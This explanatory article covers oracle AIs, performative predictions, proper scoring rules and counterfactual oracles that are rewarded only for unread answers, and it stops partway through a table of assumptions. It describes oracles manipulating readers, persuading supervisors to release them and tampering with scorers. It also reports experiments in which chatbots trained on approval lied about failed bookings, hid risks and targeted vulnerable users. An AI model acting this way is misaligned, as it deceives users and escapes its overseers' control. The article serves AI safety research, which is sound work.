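# Oracle AI and rewards that depend on whether its message is read

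## What an oracle AI is and how its answers can change the world

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. It cannot send e-mail, move money or operate a robot. For example, someone asks what a company will earn next year, and the system returns a number or a paragraph. AI safety researchers have proposed oracles as a way to get useful work out of a very capable system without giving it the power to act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI* (2024), a reference page on the forum LessWrong.

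The debate began with containment. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed physical isolation ("boxing") and other ways to control a system that acts only by answering. They cautiously concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI. In the mid-2010s attention moved to rewards. Stuart Armstrong's post *An Oracle standard trick* (2015) recommended designing oracles to behave, by default, as if nobody would ever read their messages. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned that idea into an explicit reward scheme with a worked example.

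### The channel that stays open

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even a perfectly isolated oracle can affect the outside world through its answers, because it is useless if nobody reads them. Readers sell shares, cancel projects or change a patient's treatment in response to what they read. A sufficiently knowledgeable oracle could choose its words based on how readers will react, and in the extreme case it could talk its supervisors into giving it more control.

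Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately model the extreme case, because a design that stays safe against an arbitrarily clever oracle should also stay safe against a weaker one. Most of their oracle's possible outputs lead to an uneventful end, but at least one eventually leads people to release the system, which brings the highest reward available. A system that picks the output with the highest reward will pick that one. Nobody knows whether such a message exists for any real group of readers. The paper mentions informal games in which a person playing the oracle often persuaded a person playing the supervisor to let them out, which is slight evidence that one does.

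Ordinary forecasts raise the same difficulty, even without an escape. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicts stock prices and gets its reward after traders have acted on the prediction. If it announces that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week, and traders trust it, the company may collapse, which would earn the system full reward. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true because somebody announced it. Publishing a forecast can also make it false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that prompts governments to impose social distancing, which prevents many of the predicted cases. Researchers call any prediction whose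 publication changes the thing predicted a performative prediction.

This kind of influence can be desirable. For example, a person who asks an oracle about future risks hopes that the warning will prove false. But *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true, with a lot of freedom in how to phrase it, may choose a phrasing that brings the risk about.

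An oracle manipulates when it chooses what to say for its effect on readers or outcomes rather than for its accuracy. A forecaster who reports an honest expectation of Covid-19 cases changes the world without manipulating anyone. But a system is manipulating if it predicts that a company's shares will become worthless and chooses that prediction because it will ruin the company, even though the forecast turns out to be true.

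Other definitions of manipulation include more conditions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort them along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether the influence does harm. Incentives matter much more for the design of rewards than secrecy or harm, since a system can choose a forecast for its effects even when the forecast is public and harms nobody. Carroll and colleagues informally say that an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour raises the system's reward during training. They add that a system may never act on an incentive because it lacks the data or capacity, and that language models can learn manipulative habits from the human text they imitate, whatever the objective. An analysis of rewards therefore covers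 only one source of manipulation, though probably a large one.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

An agent chooses its outputs for their consequences. A system that can only give answers may or may not be an agent. Carroll and colleagues cite a rough test from Kenton and co-workers: an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. By this test, a forecaster that ignores how readers react to its answers is not an agent. A forecaster that considers those reactions when searching for the answer with the highest reward is an agent, even if it outputs only a single number.

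Everitt and colleagues treat a system as an agent whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, and they think present-day systems already qualify. They think this remains true after training ends and rewards stop, because the frozen system still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. Designers might be able to train a capable predictor that is not an agent, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do so in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The reward schemes below are for the harder case, in which the oracle does maximise its reward.

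A reward is a number that the oracle receives for its answer, and training adjusts the system so that it earns more. An episode is one question, its answer and the reward for that answer. Designers intend only the current episode to count, so an oracle should gain nothing today by making tomorrow's questions easier. In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about the 2017 work, a commenter objected that this just assumes the AI will cooperate. An oracle that plans across episodes could give the same dangerous answer to every question until somebody read it. Armstrong replied that the designers give the oracle its reward, so they can define it separately for each episode and train the system in the same way. His reply addresses the objective that the designers set, but it leaves open whether training produces a system that pursues that objective or another one that fitted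 the training data equally well. Researchers call this problem inner alignment.

### Paying for an honest forecast

The standard way to reward accuracy is with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected reward when it reports its true expectation, provided that the report does not affect the outcome. Rules that look reasonable can lack this property. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, announces a probability $p$, and receives $p$ points if it rains and $1-p$ points if it stays dry. Its expected score is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which increases with $p$, so the forecaster does best by announcing that rain is certain.

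Squared error does better. Let $X$ be the outcome, $m$ the forecaster's expectation of $X$, $\sigma^2$ the variance of $X$ and $p$ the report, and let the reward be $-(X-p)^2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(X-p)^2\right] = -\mathbb{E}\left[\big((X-m)+(m-p)\big)^2\right]$$

$$= -\sigma^2-(m-p)^2.$$

The cross term $2(m-p)\,\mathbb{E}[X-m]$ disappears because $X-m$ averages to zero. If the report cannot affect the outcome, $\sigma^2$ is constant, so the expected reward is highest when $p=m$, which makes the other term zero. For example, if a company will earn 2 or 10 with equal probability, the expectation is 6 and the variance is 16, so a report of 6 has an expected reward of −16 and a report of 7 has −17. Moving the report away from the expectation in either direction lowers the expected reward by the square of the distance.

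Squared error belongs to a family. Armstrong and O'Rourke build a proper scoring rule from any strictly convex, differentiable function $g$:

$$S_g(X,p) = g(p) + (X-p)\,g'(p).$$

The expected score is the height, at $m$, of the line that touches the curve $g$ at $p$. Such a line lies below a convex curve everywhere except at the point of contact, so the forecaster again does best with $p=m$. Choosing $g(p)=p^2$ gives $X^2-(X-p)^2$, which is the negative squared error plus a term, $X^2$, that Armstrong and O'Rourke set aside because the oracle has no influence over it. Probability forecasts can also use the logarithmic rule, which scores the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. This score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative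 predictions with proper scoring rules*, so rewards of this type are already routine in machine learning.

The whole argument depends on the proviso. Boeken and colleagues find it stated outright in McCarthy's work of 1956, which assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules has kept the assumption. Drop it, and the expectation and variance of the outcome both become functions of the report, so that the expected reward is

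$$-\sigma^2(p) - \big(m(p)-p\big)^2.$$

The oracle can now increase its reward by giving an answer that brings the outcome closer to that answer. It can also do so by making the outcome less variable, whether or not anybody likes the result. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* finds that an expert adviser rewarded for accuracy gains by steering the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) raises the same concern about oracles and warns that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even when no prediction is self-fulfilling. The $X^2$ term, which could be ignored earlier, now matters too because the oracle can influence it, and two rules that were interchangeable may reward different answers.

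Sometimes even an honest forecaster cannot give an accurate answer. In a simplified version of the Covid-19 example, Boeken and colleagues suppose that officials impose distancing exactly when the announced probability of many cases exceeds one half, and that distancing always works. Announcing a probability above one half then makes the true probability 0, while announcing any other probability makes it 1.

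### A company whose profit depends on the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own example is gentler and easier to compute with. They invented 26 companies and gave each a fixed profit for the case in which nobody reads a forecast. One of these companies would earn 6. If people do read a forecast $p$, investors and customers react to it, and the company earns 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the forecast:

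$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times p = 4.2 + 0.6p.$$

Each extra point in the forecast adds 0.6 to the company's profit. Suppose the oracle correctly works out that the company would earn 6 and announces 6. The company then earns $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$, so the forecast is wrong by 1.8. If the oracle announces 7.8 instead, the profit rises to 8.88, and the forecast is still wrong. If it announces 3, the profit is 6, but the forecast is wrong by 3.

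"What will this company earn?" can therefore mean two things. The company would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, but once people have read it, earnings depend on which forecast they read. The designers choose which question the oracle answers by deciding which outcomes the scoring rule scores. Real investors would not respond along a straight line, and they might well stop listening to an oracle that kept missing. The simplification is still useful because the example has no randomness in the profits, so once we know what the company would earn if nobody read the forecast, any remaining error in a published forecast comes from its readers' reactions.

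### Three ways to pay

Suppose the designers add a device that occasionally hides the answer at random, which we call an erasure event, $E$. When it happens, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated scorer waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and issues any reward due. Let $I_E$ be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and let $S(X,p)$ be a proper scoring rule. The designers can then reward the oracle in three ways.

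| Scheme | Reward | What the forecast has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Paid whatever happens | $S(X,p)$ | $4.2+0.6p$ almost always, 6 after a rare erasure |
| Paid when read | $(1-I_E)\,S(X,p)$ | $4.2+0.6p$ |
| Paid only when unread | $I_E\,S(X,p)$ | 6 |

A designer who gave no thought to readers would reward the oracle whether or not anyone reads its answer. If the chance of erasure is 1%, this scheme puts 99% of the weight on profit that the forecast itself has shifted, so in practice it is close to rewarding the oracle only when somebody reads the answer. Rewarding it only when the answer stays unread produces what Armstrong and O'Rourke call a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would read it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes such an oracle as unable to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so. Rewarding only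 unread answers does not suit every question. Armstrong's 2015 post excludes designs that define accuracy by how readers react, since an erased answer provokes no reaction to score.

For each scheme, it matters whether it rewards manipulation, meaning that the oracle can get more reward by choosing a forecast for its effect on the company. It also matters whether this changes if the oracle can affect its own chance of being read. The table treats erasure as a lottery that no message can bias, which may not be true of a real device. Any safety that a scheme provides should also be compared with the safety of AI agents in general. Everitt and colleagues credit question-answering systems with two advantages over agents that act step by step in an environment: they do not affect the world directly, and they do not plan long-term. The oracle in the company example had both advantages, and it still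 raised profit by 1.8 by giving one honest number.

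## Oracles rewarded when their message is read

The oracle that announced a profit of 6 correctly predicted what the company would have earned without a forecast, but its number was off by 1.8 from what the company earned with one. An oracle rewarded only after people have read the forecast and reacted to it would do better to announce a different number. The best number depends on what the designers measure, and "rewarded when read" can mean three different things.

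The designers might reward the oracle for accuracy. They would publish its forecast, wait for investors and customers to react, and compare the forecast with the profit that follows. The oracle gets the reward if the two match, regardless of why they match.

They might ask the reader for a rating instead, such as a thumbs up. Readers usually give a rating as soon as they see the answer, long before anybody knows the outcome, so the rating rewards the impression the answer makes. An investor who already owns shares in a company may well rate a profit forecast of 12 above one of 6, regardless of the company's actual profit.

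The designers might instead give the oracle a reward of 1 if somebody reads its message and 0 if the device erases it. If the device erases messages at random 1% of the time, every possible message has an expected reward of 0.99, so the oracle has no reason to manipulate anyone or to be accurate. But if readers choose which messages to open, the oracle can influence that choice, and the reward encourages it to attract their attention.

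### Accuracy measured after people have reacted

When people read a forecast $p$, the company earns $4.2+0.6p$. Under squared error the reward is therefore

$$-\big(4.2+0.6p-p\big)^2=-\big(4.2-0.4p\big)^2.$$

This is at most zero, and it equals zero when $p = 4.2+0.6p$, which gives $p=10.5$. The oracle announces 10.5, the company earns $4.2+6.3=10.5$, and the oracle gets a perfect score. The forecast is self-fulfilling and raises the company's profit by 75%.

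This is hard to call manipulation, because 10.5 is the only accurate forecast that anyone could publish about this company. Readers can rely on it, although they don't learn directly that the company would have earned 6 if no forecast had been published. In this toy economy they could calculate that figure by dividing the forecast by 1.75, since the same ratio holds for all 26 companies, but real investors would not react so predictably.

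The result depends on a detail that looks harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke's family of proper scoring rules includes $2pX-p^2$, where $X$ is the outcome. Call it the product score, since its main term multiplies the forecast by the outcome. When the forecast cannot affect $X$, the product score and squared error always favour the same answer. Put $X=4.2+0.6p$ into it, though, and the reward becomes

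$$2p(4.2+0.6p)-p^2=8.4p+0.2p^2,$$

which keeps rising as $p$ rises. The oracle gains by forecasting as high as the designers allow. If they cap forecasts at 25, it announces 25, the company earns 19.2, and the forecast is wrong by 5.8. The oracle receives 335 for this, against 110.25 for the accurate forecast of 10.5.

The two rules differ by a single term:

$$2pX-p^2=X^2-(X-p)^2.$$

An oracle rewarded when its answers are read can influence $X^2$. Armstrong and O'Rourke could ignore this term because their oracle earns nothing from read answers. The product score in effect adds a bonus equal to the square of the company's profit. At a forecast of 25, that bonus is about 369, which easily outweighs the penalty of about 34 for being wrong.

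The problem remains when profit reacts less strongly to the forecast. Suppose that each point of forecast adds only 0.3 to profit, so that the company earns $4.2+0.3p$. The self-fulfilling forecast is then 6. Under the product score, the reward is $8.4p-0.4p^2$, which now has a maximum, at a forecast of 10.5. The company actually earns 7.35 after that forecast, so the oracle still exaggerates by more than three points. A designer who chose between the two rules for convenience would therefore determine whether the oracle tells the truth without realizing it.

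Occasional erasure does not rescue either rule as long as the designers go on paying for read answers. Suppose that the device erases 1% of answers and the scorer pays by squared error in every case. The expected reward is

$$-0.99\,(4.2-0.4p)^2-0.01\,(6-p)^2,$$

and the best forecast is about 10.23. The erased episodes have drawn the oracle only about 6% of the way from 10.5 back to 6. Even if the device erased half of all answers, the best forecast would be about 6.62. Under the product score a 1% chance of erasure changes nothing, because the expected reward still rises with every increase in the forecast.

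### Forecasting a bank run

Squared error led to an accurate answer in the company example because the profits had no randomness in them. Yes/no events are less forgiving. Let $f(p)$ be the true probability of an event once people have read the forecast $p$. The outcome is 1 or 0, so its variance is $f(p)\,(1-f(p))$, and the expected reward under squared error is

$$-f(p)\,\big(1-f(p)\big)-\big(f(p)-p\big)^2.$$

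The variance term is closest to zero when the event is nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to, so an oracle with any influence can gain by pushing the probability towards 0 or 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

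$$f(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Three forecasts are self-fulfilling: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper prints any one of them, it is exactly right. Applying squared error to the formula gives these rewards:

| Forecast of a run | True chance once published | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The oracle does best by announcing that the run is certain. That forecast overstates the chance of a run by 5.4 percentage points, and it makes a run very likely at a bank that would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10%. No low forecast earns more than about −0.078. The logarithmic rule, which penalizes false certainty without limit, reduces the exaggeration. The best forecast falls to about 97%, with a true chance of about 94%, so the oracle still chooses a forecast that makes a run very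 likely.

This is manipulation in a way that the forecast of 10.5 was not. A forecast of 10% in the newspaper would have been accurate and done much less harm. The oracle didn't choose it because announcing that a run is certain makes the outcome more predictable. A run then has a 94.6% chance of happening, whereas after a forecast of 10% the bank has only a 90% chance of escaping one.

### How far the best forecast can stray

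Oesterheld and colleagues ask how general this is. They treat a forecast as honest when it matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it, so the honest forecasts are exactly the fixed points. They compare these with the forecast that earns the highest expected score.

The two almost never coincide. For a yes/no event, take any proper scoring rule from the family built on a convex function $g$. Its expected score is $g(p)+\big(f(p)-p\big)\,g'(p)$. At a maximum strictly between 0 and 1 the derivative of this expression is zero, and rearranging gives

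$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{g'(p)}{g''(p)}.$$

The left side is the forecaster's error. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point, so that $f'(p)=0$, or if $p$ minimizes $g$, which for squared error means a forecast of exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability of either case is zero. They also show that having a unique fixed point does not guarantee honesty. For every strictly proper rule and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a world in which that forecast is the only self-fulfilling one and public reaction dampens the forecaster's influence, but some dishonest forecast still scores higher.

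How large the error gets depends on the influence. For squared error the right-hand side is $f'(p)\,(p-\tfrac12)$, so if each extra point of forecast moves the true probability by at most $\alpha$ points, the error is at most $\alpha/2$. The best-scoring forecast can lie at most $\alpha/(2(1-\alpha))$ from the fixed point, provided that $\alpha$ is below 1. (Oesterheld and colleagues state both bounds as straight-line distances between lists of probabilities, which makes their figures larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$.)

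If $\alpha=0.2$, ten extra points in the forecast make the event two points more likely. When the honest forecast is 87.5%, a score-maximising oracle announces 100%, and the true chance rises to 90%. The forecast is wrong by 10 points and lies 12.5 points from the fixed point, the maximum that the bounds allow. When the honest forecast is 80%, the oracle announces 90% and the true chance is 82%. Under the logarithmic rule, the oracle in this second case announces about 85.5% and the true chance is about 81%, so the forecast is roughly half as far off.

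These errors are large for a modest influence. In simulations with yes/no events and linear reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found their bounds tight for values of $\alpha$ up to one half. They then drew 1,000 random reaction functions for questions with five possible answers, and 948 of the runs finished. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the truth and 0.15 away from the fixed point, in straight-line distance. Moving seven percentage points of probability from one answer to another produces a distance of about 0.10. Nobody knows how closely these random functions resemble real readers' reactions.

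A different scoring rule can help, up to a point. For yes/no events, if the designers know a limit on the oracle's influence, they can choose a rule steep enough that the highest-scoring forecast is as close to honest as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules for this, but these make the importance of accuracy very uneven across the probability scale. By their formula, accuracy near a probability of 2/3 counts $e^{L/(6\sqrt2\,\epsilon)}$ times as much as accuracy near 1/2, where $L$ is the limit on influence and $\epsilon$ is the error the designers will tolerate. With $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the factor is about 130,000. An AI trained this way might forecast well in one part of the scale and badly in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with such a guarantee, the importance of accuracy grows exponentially in this way. If several honest forecasts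 exist, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them.

This remedy fails for questions with three or more possible answers. For any proper scoring rule the designers pick, some reaction function within the same limit on influence will make the highest-scoring forecast dishonest, by an amount that shrinks only in proportion to that limit.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation in a model of yes/no forecasts with audits. Chan constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only particular forms of influence. Chan's result therefore does not contradict their negative result, which covers every reaction function within a given limit. Scoring two predictors jointly is a different approach, since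 it changes the set-up as well as the rule.

### When paying for read accuracy is harmless

The results so far assume that the oracle considers how each possible forecast would affect the world. A simpler procedure is to publish a forecast, see what happens and publish that figure next time. If the company's undisturbed profit stays at 6, the forecasts run 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on towards 10.5. In the bank example, the forecasts settle at 10% if they start below 60% and at 90% if they start above it. Each of these end points is an honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues think that a system like this could be safer, because its forecasts are accurate and it never chooses among fixed points to get a better score. It can still end up predicting the bank run if it starts above 60%.

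Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend that people who read every reply from an oracle with a fixed list of answers look for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies. They call such questions "top answer preserving". Suppose the oracle has to name the share on a list that will rise most over the next week. If one share would rise far more than the others anyway, naming it changes little. If five shares would otherwise rise equally and investors buy whichever one the oracle names, any of the five answers would be about equally correct once given, so the oracle decides the winner. To choose a suitable question, the person asking needs to know roughly how readers will react, which is often hard to predict for important questions.

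### Paying for approval

Several groups have trained language models on the reactions of readers. None of the experiments described below involves an oracle in the strict sense, with a scoring rule and an erasure event, but their results are the closest evidence available on which behaviors are rewarded when the reward depends on approval.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards well-rated replies and away from badly rated ones, and they repeated this until approval stopped rising. The conversations included therapy-like talks, help with bookings,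 advice on risky choices and political questions.

The booking conversations show most clearly how approval and accuracy can diverge. The chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or talked the user out of the trip. Users gave their ratings before they could discover the truth, as an oracle's readers would if they rated a forecast on the day they read it.

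The advice conversations come closer to a self-fulfilling forecast. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Training taught the chatbot to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead, so it earned its reward by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up is unrealistic, and it builds in the link between the harmful act and the good rating.

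In the therapy-like talks they also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Average approval is highest when the model treats the two groups differently, so the reward reinforces this. Treating them differently also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were of this kind, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

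The therapy-like conversations lasted one exchange and the others at most two, so limiting an oracle's goals to the current episode would not have prevented the harm. Obvious fixes also did little. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, but this barely reduced the harm. When they used another model to filter out bad conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

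The experiment does not show how often real people reward such behaviour, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves. The model also did not need to reason about its readers, since training reinforced whichever replies earned good ratings. A very capable oracle might find such replies by planning, before training had rewarded them, but an experiment with a small model is poor evidence of how likely that is.

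*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tests whether a model that stops reporting the truth has lost track of it. It compares the information the model has seen with what the model tells users, using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The association fell from 0.575 before fine-tuning on human feedback to 0.269 afterwards. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggest that it could still identify the truth about as well as before but had become less inclined to report it. This is a worse problem for oracles than ignorance, because better knowledge of the world would not fix it.

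### Competing for an audience

Most messages compete with others, and their writers are rewarded for winning readers over. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. The model being trained wrote two messages for each source text. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and picked the one they preferred. One training method used only the majority's choice. Another, which El and Zou call text feedback, also taught the model to predict the readers' comments.

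A separate model then checked the sales messages for misrepresentation of the product, and the election and social media messages for disinformation. The results for text feedback are below. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate against the untrained model was.

| Task and model | Gain in wins | False messages before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
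| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehood rose in five cases out of six, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou correctly report the largest rise as 188.6% more disinformation, but the percentage makes three extra false posts in every hundred sound more dramatic. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures come from two different models.

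In one exception, Llama won more readers on social media while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter, so lying was not the only way to win. In another, Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful with almost no gain in sales, so the reward is unlikely to explain all of that change. The experiment supports only the claim that a reward for being preferred does not penalise falsehood and that training on it often increases falsehood, which is weaker than the paper's title suggests. People do seem to share some of the simulated readers' tastes, since human participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. That test measured which pitch people found more persuasive, but did not check whether the false claims were the reason.

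In El and Zou's set-up, readers see both messages before choosing, so the models compete to be preferred rather than to be read. *CHASE* (2026) comes closer to a reward for visibility. In its simulation, a language model ranks documents, and creators repeatedly rewrite their documents to rank higher. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features that the ranking favoured became less closely tied to quality, as rated by independent judges. The size and course of the change varied widely between subjects. Control runs separated this effect from that of rewriting itself. Documents that ranked higher also tended to receive more citations in generated answers, which supports using rank as a stand-in for being seen. Because the ranker stayed fixed throughout, the creators weakened the link between rank and quality by adapting to the ranker, without needing to corrupt it.

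## Oracles rewarded only when their message is not read

The forecasts of 10.5 for the company and 100% for the bank run scored well because readers reacted to them before the outcome was scored. A counterfactual oracle cannot earn reward this way, because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody has read.

### From tennis matches to a random eraser

The design grew out of an exchange between the researchers Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong on an AI safety forum. Fallenstein imagined a predictor that has to list the results of a tennis player's ten matches before they are played. The player sees the list after two matches. If it shows ten losses, the player is so discouraged that they are certain to lose the other eight. With any other list, the player has a 75% chance of winning each match.

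A predictor that maximises its number of correct entries would get an average of 7.5 right by listing ten wins. It would average 8.5 by listing ten losses, because it would get the last eight right and have a 25% chance on each of the first two. It therefore announces ten losses, even though the player is likely to win each of the first two matches.

Fallenstein noticed that, in this calculation, the list both changes the matches and is compared with them to score the predictor. Fallenstein proposed having the predictor search for a list that scores best in the world where that same list has been announced. A list of ten losses fails this test because, in the world where it has been announced, two wins followed by eight losses would score 9.5. A list of ten wins passes. Fallenstein admitted having no strong argument that the method prevents manipulation in general. The bank example shows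 one gap, because forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all pass and the method does not choose among them.

Armstrong thought the problem had a much simpler solution. He proposed running the message through a "scrubber" with a tiny chance of erasing it, and having the predictor maximise its accuracy assuming the message is erased. A player who never sees a list presumably wins 75% of matches, so the predictor announces ten wins. It doesn't have to work out how the player would react to each possible list. This proposal became the "standard trick" of his 2015 post.

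Two years later, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong 2017), an earlier version of the paper with O'Rourke, introduced the explicit reward. It presented manipulation as a puzzle about eavesdropping. Alice asks the oracle a question, and Eve hears everything Alice hears. The oracle holds a secret key and gets the highest possible reward if Eve learns it. The key stands for an argument that would persuade Alice to release the oracle, and Alice does not know how long such an argument has to be. She could keep the answers very short, but a counterfactual oracle's answers can be any length, because Eve sees the message only after the oracle can no longer earn a reward.

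Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was working on a related scheme for supervising AI systems, called Counterfactual Human Oversight. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, records a recommended grant of $50,000 for the project.

### One episode

Suppose Alice wants to know what a company will earn next year. She first has to turn her question into a quantity $X$ that a machine can look up later, such as the net profit in the company's annual report. The oracle receives the question and outputs a forecast $p$. The device then erases the forecast with 1% probability.

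In 99 episodes out of 100, the device lets the answer through. The scorer immediately records a reward of 0, the episode ends and the operators shut the oracle down. Alice opens the message only after that, so nothing she does next, even releasing the system, can change the oracle's reward for that episode. If she read the message before the scorer recorded the zero, it could persuade her to enter a different number.

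In the remaining episode, the device blocks the answer. Alice learns this and carries on without a forecast. The oracle has no further contact with the outside world, and its answer stays in a sealed memory. A year later, the scorer takes the profit from the agreed source, compares it with the stored forecast and issues the reward $S(X,p)$. Alice has to wait until then to ask again, because her behaviour after an erasure is part of the world that the oracle forecasts.

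Because scoring is automated, the question must be precise enough for a machine to determine the answer. A question such as "Is this a good research proposal?" is harder to use than one about how many patents the proposal will lead to. Armstrong considers letting Alice supply some of the values, but she would have to enter them dispassionately after an erasure, without knowing the forecast.

Alice can still ask many useful questions this way. To ask for the probability of an event, she sets $X$ to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely, and how likely it is. The oracle then names an outcome $x$ with a probability $p$, and the scorer applies a rule $S_g$ in which the convex function $g$ is also increasing. If $x$ has probability $q$ after an erasure, the oracle does best by reporting $p=q$, which gives an expected score of $g(q)$.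 Because $g$ is increasing, the oracle gets the highest expected score by naming the outcome with the largest $q$.

### Why the best answer ignores readers

Since $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for a forecast $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[I_E\,S(X,p)\right]=P(E)\,\mathbb{E}\left[S(X,p)\mid E\right]+P(\text{not }E)\cdot 0.$$

The second term is zero for every forecast. In the first, $P(E)$ is a positive constant, so the oracle only has to maximise the expected score after an erasure. Nobody has seen $p$ in that case, so the distribution of $X$ does not depend on $p$. This is exactly the proviso that proper scoring rules need. The best answer is therefore

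$$p^*=\mathbb{E}[X\mid E],$$

the expected outcome given that nobody reads the forecast.

Squared error makes the difference from a read forecast easy to see. If $X$ has mean $m_E$ and variance $\sigma_E^2$ after an erasure, the expected reward is

$$-P(E)\left(\sigma_E^2+(m_E-p)^2\right).$$

Unlike a read forecast, this one cannot change $m_E$ or $\sigma_E^2$, so the oracle can only reduce the distance between $p$ and $m_E$.

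For the company, $m_E$ is 6 and the variance is zero. A forecast of 10.5, which earned a perfect score when the designers rewarded read answers, now has an expected reward of $-0.01\times 4.5^2$, or about −0.2, while a forecast of 6 has an expected reward of 0. The product score, which used to push the forecast up to the designers' cap, now gives $0.01\,(12p-p^2)$. This is also highest at 6, so the best forecast is the same under both rules.

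Under this scheme, a forecast can still be inaccurate once people read it. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% if the newspaper prints no forecast. The oracle announces 20% because that maximizes its expected squared-error score after an erasure. This score is −0.16, compared with −0.80 for announcing that a run is certain. Once readers see the forecast, their reaction lowers the true chance to 15.8%, according to the curve in Oesterheld and colleagues' example, so the printed forecast is about four points too high. But the oracle gained nothing from the readers' reaction, and it would have announced 20% even if the reaction had raised the chance.

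The scheme removes the oracle's gain from manipulation, but its answers can still do harm. If a bank would collapse even without a forecast, the oracle's honest answer could make the collapse come sooner. The reward does not favour or penalise the answer for that effect.

The erasure rate does not affect which answer is best for the oracle, only how much expected reward it loses by giving a worse one. At a 1% erasure rate, a forecast that is off by one point loses 0.01 in expected reward, and at one in a million it loses a millionth. A perfect maximiser would give the same answer in both cases, but a real training process may not be sensitive to such a small difference.

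### What the derivation assumes

The derivation uses four assumptions, and each rules out a way in which the oracle could again gain from shaping events.

| Assumption | What it requires | What the oracle could gain from if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure does not depend on the answer | $P(E\mid p)=P(E)$ | Changing its chance of being read |
| An erased answer has no effect on the outcome | $\mathbb{E}[X\mid E,p]=\mathbb{E}[X\mid E]$ | Influencing the world through a leak |
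| The scorer is sound | The reward after erasure really is $S(X,p)$ | Tampering with the scorer or its data |
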